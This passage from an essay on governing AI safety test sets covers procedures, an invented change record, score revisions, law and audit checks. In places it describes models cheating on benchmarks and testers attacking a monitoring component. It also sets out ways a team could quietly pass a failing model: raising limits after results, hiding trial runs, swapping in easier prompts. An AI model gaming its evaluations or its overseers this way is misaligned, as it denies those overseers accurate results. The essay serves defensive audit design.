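Nearly everyone in a start-up gains from a launch, though, and the accountant may own shares. The company should therefore pay an outsider to decide on the few changes that would turn a fail into a pass, with a fee that doesn't depend on the decision. Two small developers could also approve each other's changes under a confidentiality agreement. This would cost very little, but each would have a reason to be lenient in the hope that the other would be lenient in return.

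### Published procedures

The procedures that laboratories and researchers have published govern whole safety policies or model releases. They mostly don't mention test sets, but they show how organizations divide the power to change a rule.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, wrote *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* as a template for developers whose models are not yet among the most capable. The template requires a committee to review and approve every update at least two weeks before the developer adopts it. The developer publishes the update when it takes effect and keeps a changelog with links to earlier versions. The template has blanks for numerical limits, such as the highest score a model may reach on a test of biology protocols before stricter rules apply. A developer can change these limits or add benchmarks only through the same process.

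The template also leaves the committee's membership blank, so a developer could appoint the people responsible for the launch. It does not rule out a change made to suit one model. If a model crossed a limit, the committee could approve a higher one the next day. The model would be within the new limit when it took effect two weeks later, which is also when the public would first hear about it. A yearly outside audit and a channel for anonymous complaints, both of which METR includes, might discourage such changes.

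OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties, names seven people or bodies that may propose updates to it, including the Safety Advisory Group, the general counsel and executive leadership. The legal department runs the process and decides which updates the framework needs. Material updates go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", and OpenAI publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days.

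OpenAI's "Update and approval process" section doesn't name anyone whose approval an update needs. Oversight might mean that a board can refuse an update, or only that it receives a presentation. The publication deadline is also looser than METR's, since it runs from the date of the update. OpenAI could change a rule, release a model under the new version and explain the change three weeks later without breaking its own procedure.

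The Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which OpenAI has since begun to rewrite, is clearer about who decides. The Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee decides. Leadership appoints the group's members and chair for renewable one-year terms. Leadership can also act without the group, because OpenAI did not want the group to be able to "filibuster". The board can reverse a decision after it is made, so the first person in the chain who isn't responsible for the launch date is a board member reviewing a decision already made.

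OpenAI partly makes up for this by promising to document the group's decisions and reasoning and by letting employees ask for a summary of the test results and recommendations, apart from highly sensitive details. An engineer who remembers a different limit would therefore have a way to find out what happened. OpenAI's more recent *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that a model needs a safety review before it advances from research to internal use and from there to release. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, but that wording doesn't specify which ones are.

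A stricter design comes from Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a proposed system for controlling high-risk AI models. Each candidate has a signed manifest that identifies the model, its system prompt and its tools, and lists the risk the developer measured in each area, the limit for that area, any unresolved problems and an expiry date. A safety approver and a security approver, independent of each other's work, sign the manifest's hash with cryptographic keys. The system admits the candidate only if the signatures are valid, the manifest hasn't expired, no blocking problem is open, every required safeguard is ready and, for every area *d*,

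*q*_d ≤ β_d

where *q*_d is the measured risk and β_d the limit. If any condition fails, the candidate stays offline. A material change to an approved release cancels the approval, and the developer has to test again and collect new signatures.

Eslamimehr proves that this gate is monotone, meaning that lowering a limit or adding an open problem can't make an ineligible candidate eligible. The theorem covers only changes that make the gate stricter. Raising β_d from 1.0% to 1.5%, for example, would admit a candidate with a measured risk of 1.4%. The signatures protect against this because the new limit changes the hash, so both approvers must sign again. Their new signatures would prove that they accepted the higher limit, but not that they did so before they knew the result.

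The design is also largely untested. Eslamimehr checked it with small mathematical models. One of them, with 8 states and 11 transitions, confirms that a release goes offline after a material change. The signing service exists only as a specification. The idea would still be fairly easy to use for a release set, because the technical reviewer and the approver could each sign the hash of the new manifest together with the change record. Editing the record later would invalidate both signatures.

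### A completed record

This invented record concerns the harmless prompt about a lost key, which had a label that treated all lock-picking instructions as unsafe.

```
change:         7-A to 8-A
kind:           relabelling, prompt 413 (user's own front door)
old_label:      any lock-picking instructions count as unsafe
new_label:      instructions for the user's own door are safe
reason:         old label contradicts rule 12 of the content policy
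                in force at the freeze on 2026-07-06
candidate:      build 2026-08-17, scored on 7-A on 2026-08-19
proposer:       model engineer, 2026-08-20
  had_seen:     the candidate's total and its 11 flagged answers
reviewer:       evaluation lead, organized both reviews below
  had_seen:     the candidate's total
label_review:   two people, 2026-08-21, agreed on the new label
  had_seen:     the prompt and the policy, no answers, no scores
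answer_review:  two people, 2026-08-24 to 2026-08-28, read all 1,000
                answers from the candidate and 200 from the released
                model, and found no further errors
  had_seen:     answers without model names or verdicts
review_rule:    full review for any count from 5 to 15, set before
                the candidate's run
approver:       head of internal audit, 2026-08-31
  new label:    accepted before seeing any score
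  use now:      accepted after seeing the scores below
scores:         candidate        11 -> 10 unsafe, fail -> pass
                released model    6 ->  5 unsafe, pass -> pass
                older model       9 ->  9 unsafe, pass -> pass
flipped:        2 answers, both from unsafe to safe
past_year:      4 label changes, 3 towards safe, 1 towards unsafe
record_keeper:  compliance officer
outside_copy:   manifest 8-A, sha256 61fa...c20d, sent 2026-08-31
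```

An engineer proposed a change that helped the engineer's own model, which then exactly met the passing threshold, so a reader should be suspicious. The record lets that reader compare the old label with rule 12, see that the released model also gained an answer, and check that the reviewers read the candidate's 989 recorded passes. It also shows that the rule that triggered the full review predates the result. Without that entry, a reader couldn't rule out that the team ordered the review only because the candidate had failed.

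The record's statements about what people had seen depend on those people's honesty. The developer can check them against an automatic log of who opened the results file and when. If the log shows that the head of internal audit opened the file on 20 August, the claim to have accepted the label before seeing any score is false.

A record like this reveals the wording of a private prompt, so the developer may want to publish a shortened version. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the risks of Claude Mythos Preview, offers a reasonable way to do that. The public version has passages removed, but some outside reviewers and an internal team that stress-tests the company's claims can read the full text. Anthropic asks these readers to comment on whether the removals are appropriate.

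### Two public histories

Two histories of published scores show how much difference a record makes, although both concern mainly tests of ability and not a release set.

OpenAI published its launch page for GPT-6 Astra on the afternoon of 3 September 2026, withdrew it, and had restored it for everyone by about 5 p.m. with different figures. The company would not explain why it had withdrawn the page, but said the reason was unrelated to the scores. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, a report for Fortune, Forlini (2026) compared copies that an internet archive had saved during those hours with the next day's page.

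| Figure on the page | First copy | Later on 3 September | 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| ExploitBench (hacking), GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

OpenAI told Fortune that most scores vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. It said it had made fixes so that the page showed its best estimate of how the available models perform. It explained the last row specifically, saying that the 11.5% came from a level of reasoning that customers can't buy and that it was considering a return to 5.5%.

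The evidence doesn't show manipulation. Some of the changes made Astra look better, at least for a few hours, but others helped competitors, as when two of Anthropic's models gained between 1 and 2 points on a health benchmark. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are common because settings are still being adjusted in the days before a launch.

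It doesn't allow anyone to rule it out either. The hallucination rates of Astra and Sol fell together, by 2.2 and 2.8 points, and later rose together. This looks more like a change of grader or settings than luck in one run, but OpenAI's general explanation covers both. Knowing the number of test items would help show whether chance is a plausible cause. With 1,000 items, a drop from 42 errors to 20 would be very unlikely by chance, while with 200 items a drop from about 8 to 4 could easily be noise. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out to Forlini that Astra's system card doesn't give that number. A dated line for each figure, with the old value, the new value and the cause, would have answered most of these questions.

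The Claude Opus 4.6 card opens with lines of that kind. Anthropic lists four scores that changed in the month after launch, including the BrowseComp corrections described earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Test | Old and new score | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February | MMMU-Pro (images and text) | 70.7% to 70.6% | None |
| 17 February | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 53.1% to 53.0% | Better detection found 3 more cases of cheating |
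| 6 March | BrowseComp, single agent | 83.97% to 83.73% | Better detection found 3 more unintended solutions |
| 6 March | BrowseComp, several agents | 86.81% to 86.57% | Better detection found 11 unintended solutions, and 8 answers held up on a rerun |

All four corrections lowered the score of Anthropic's own model, which is only mildly reassuring because they were tiny and a search for cheating can hardly raise a score. Anthropic was careful to state in the log that it rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent configuration, but the log doesn't name anyone who approved the corrections.

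Some important corrections don't involve a score. On 10 February Anthropic also changed a promise in the card from covering "all future models" above a certain capability to "all future frontier models", explaining that the new wording matched its original commitment. The log quotes both versions, so readers can check them against that commitment. Three days after publishing its report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that testers had attacked one key component of a monitoring system rather than the whole system, which weakened the evidence without changing any figures. A release set's change record should also cover corrections to what the developer claims the test measures.

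OpenAI keeps a dated log for Astra's system card, and the launch page was less than two days old when Fortune examined it, so the contrast is more between the two documents than between the two companies.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, widely known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), they have to publish a framework that describes how they assess risk thresholds and apply safeguards, and to review it at least once a year. If they make major changes, they have to report them within 30 days, as Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's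 Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* explains. (GCs are general counsel, the companies' chief lawyers.)

Developers can follow the European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI designed its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy both the Code and SB 53. For both, OpenAI commits to assess the framework at least every 12 months and to publish a changelog. If it finds that it isn't following the Code, it will write a plan to correct this.

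Relabelling prompt 413 would trigger none of these duties, because they apply to the framework and not to the test items. Changing a threshold might not trigger them either. OpenAI writes in its framework that it sets in advance the scores that indicate a dangerous capability, but it doesn't list those scores, so it could apparently change one without changing the published text. The framework also covers a narrow range of risks. OpenAI's definition of them includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which picking a neighbour's lock would not cause.

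Both sets of rules might still affect an internal test set indirectly. Under SB 53, a developer has to publish a summary of its safety assessments before it releases a new model, and a large developer risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a materially false statement about its compliance. If a large developer's framework promised that an independent person approves every change to the tests, ignoring that promise could lead to a penalty. The risk also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep such promises out of the framework.

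The European route relies on the report that a developer writes on each model. OpenAI commits to update that report if it has reason to believe that its grounds for accepting the model's risks have been "materially undermined". An update would probably be required if a team found after a release that its grader had missed a third of the dangerous answers on a biological weapons test, but not if a correction changed the result by one harmless answer.

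### What an auditor can check

An auditor's findings depend first on what the developer lets the auditor see and publish. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive promised. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, with access to selected models, training data and test results. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before publishing anything it learned only from conversations with staff, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused.

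These terms suit an audit of a release set quite well, except for the word "selected". An auditor who receives only the runs the developer selected can't tell whether there were others. With full access, the auditor can make five checks.

The auditor recomputes the hash of every file and compares the manifest's hash with the copy held outside the company. This exposes any edit made after the freeze, but not labels that were already wrong or a run that used other files.

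The outside holder's timestamp for the freeze should come before the first scoring run. The developer controls the clocks on its own computers, so the time of the run should come from another source if possible, such as the billing records of a company that hosts the grader. This check can't detect anything that happened before the freeze. A team that tried an early build on 900 of the prompts in June and dropped the ones the build failed would still pass.

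To reproduce the verdict on a candidate, the auditor can recount the stored verdicts on individual answers, grade the stored answers again or run the candidate again. A recount should match exactly, and it is best done with new code because the developer's program would repeat its own bugs. Grading again may change a few verdicts if the grader isn't fully consistent, which could change the result when the count is 10 and the limit is 10. A new run is the most independent check, but a count of 12 after an original 9 proves little when a model words its answers differently each time. None of these checks reveals whether the team discarded an earlier run.

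Reviewers should count label changes by direction and timing. Honest corrections go in both directions, and their direction shouldn't depend on whether a candidate has just failed.

| When someone proposed the change | Towards a pass | Towards a fail |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone had scored the candidate | 6 | 5 |
| After the candidate had failed | 9 | 1 |

A split at least this lopsided would come up about 9% of the time even if timing made no difference. Few release sets will have enough changes to tell such a pattern from chance, so the auditor should treat it as a reason to read the ten late changes closely. The count also misses changes that no one logged as changes, such as a prompt that a team retired and replaced with an easier one on the same subject. The auditor will find those by comparing the files of successive versions.

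The auditor lists the expired exceptions and checks the product's usage records, not the owner's word, to see whether access ended on each expiry date. To find exceptions that nobody wrote down, the auditor checks every model the developer has released for a recorded pass or exception. A model with neither was released under an unwritten exception. This check still misses a new model that the developer released under an old name, as a minor update that supposedly needed no test.

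A record can pass all five checks even if it omits trial runs. If a team scores five candidates in private and logs only the one that passed, the hashes match, the times are in order and the verdict is reproducible. But an undeserved pass may be far more likely than if the team had scored only one candidate.

Trial runs leave traces because each one needs about 1,000 gradings. If the log lists two runs of a public model and one of the candidate, the grader should have handled roughly 3,000 answers, plus a few retries. If the bill is for 8,000, someone should explain the difference to the auditor. The extra gradings may be legitimate, since the team also has to test the grader and regrade old answers. There is no bill if the grader runs on the developer's own machines or if somebody reads the answers without using the grader. In the first case, the auditor has to rely on usage logs that the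 developer could edit.

Preventing such runs is more effective than searching for them. The developer can give the only copy of the prompts to someone outside the development team, who runs every test and counts the attempts. However, an engineer who helped write the prompts can still remember some of them, which no log will record.
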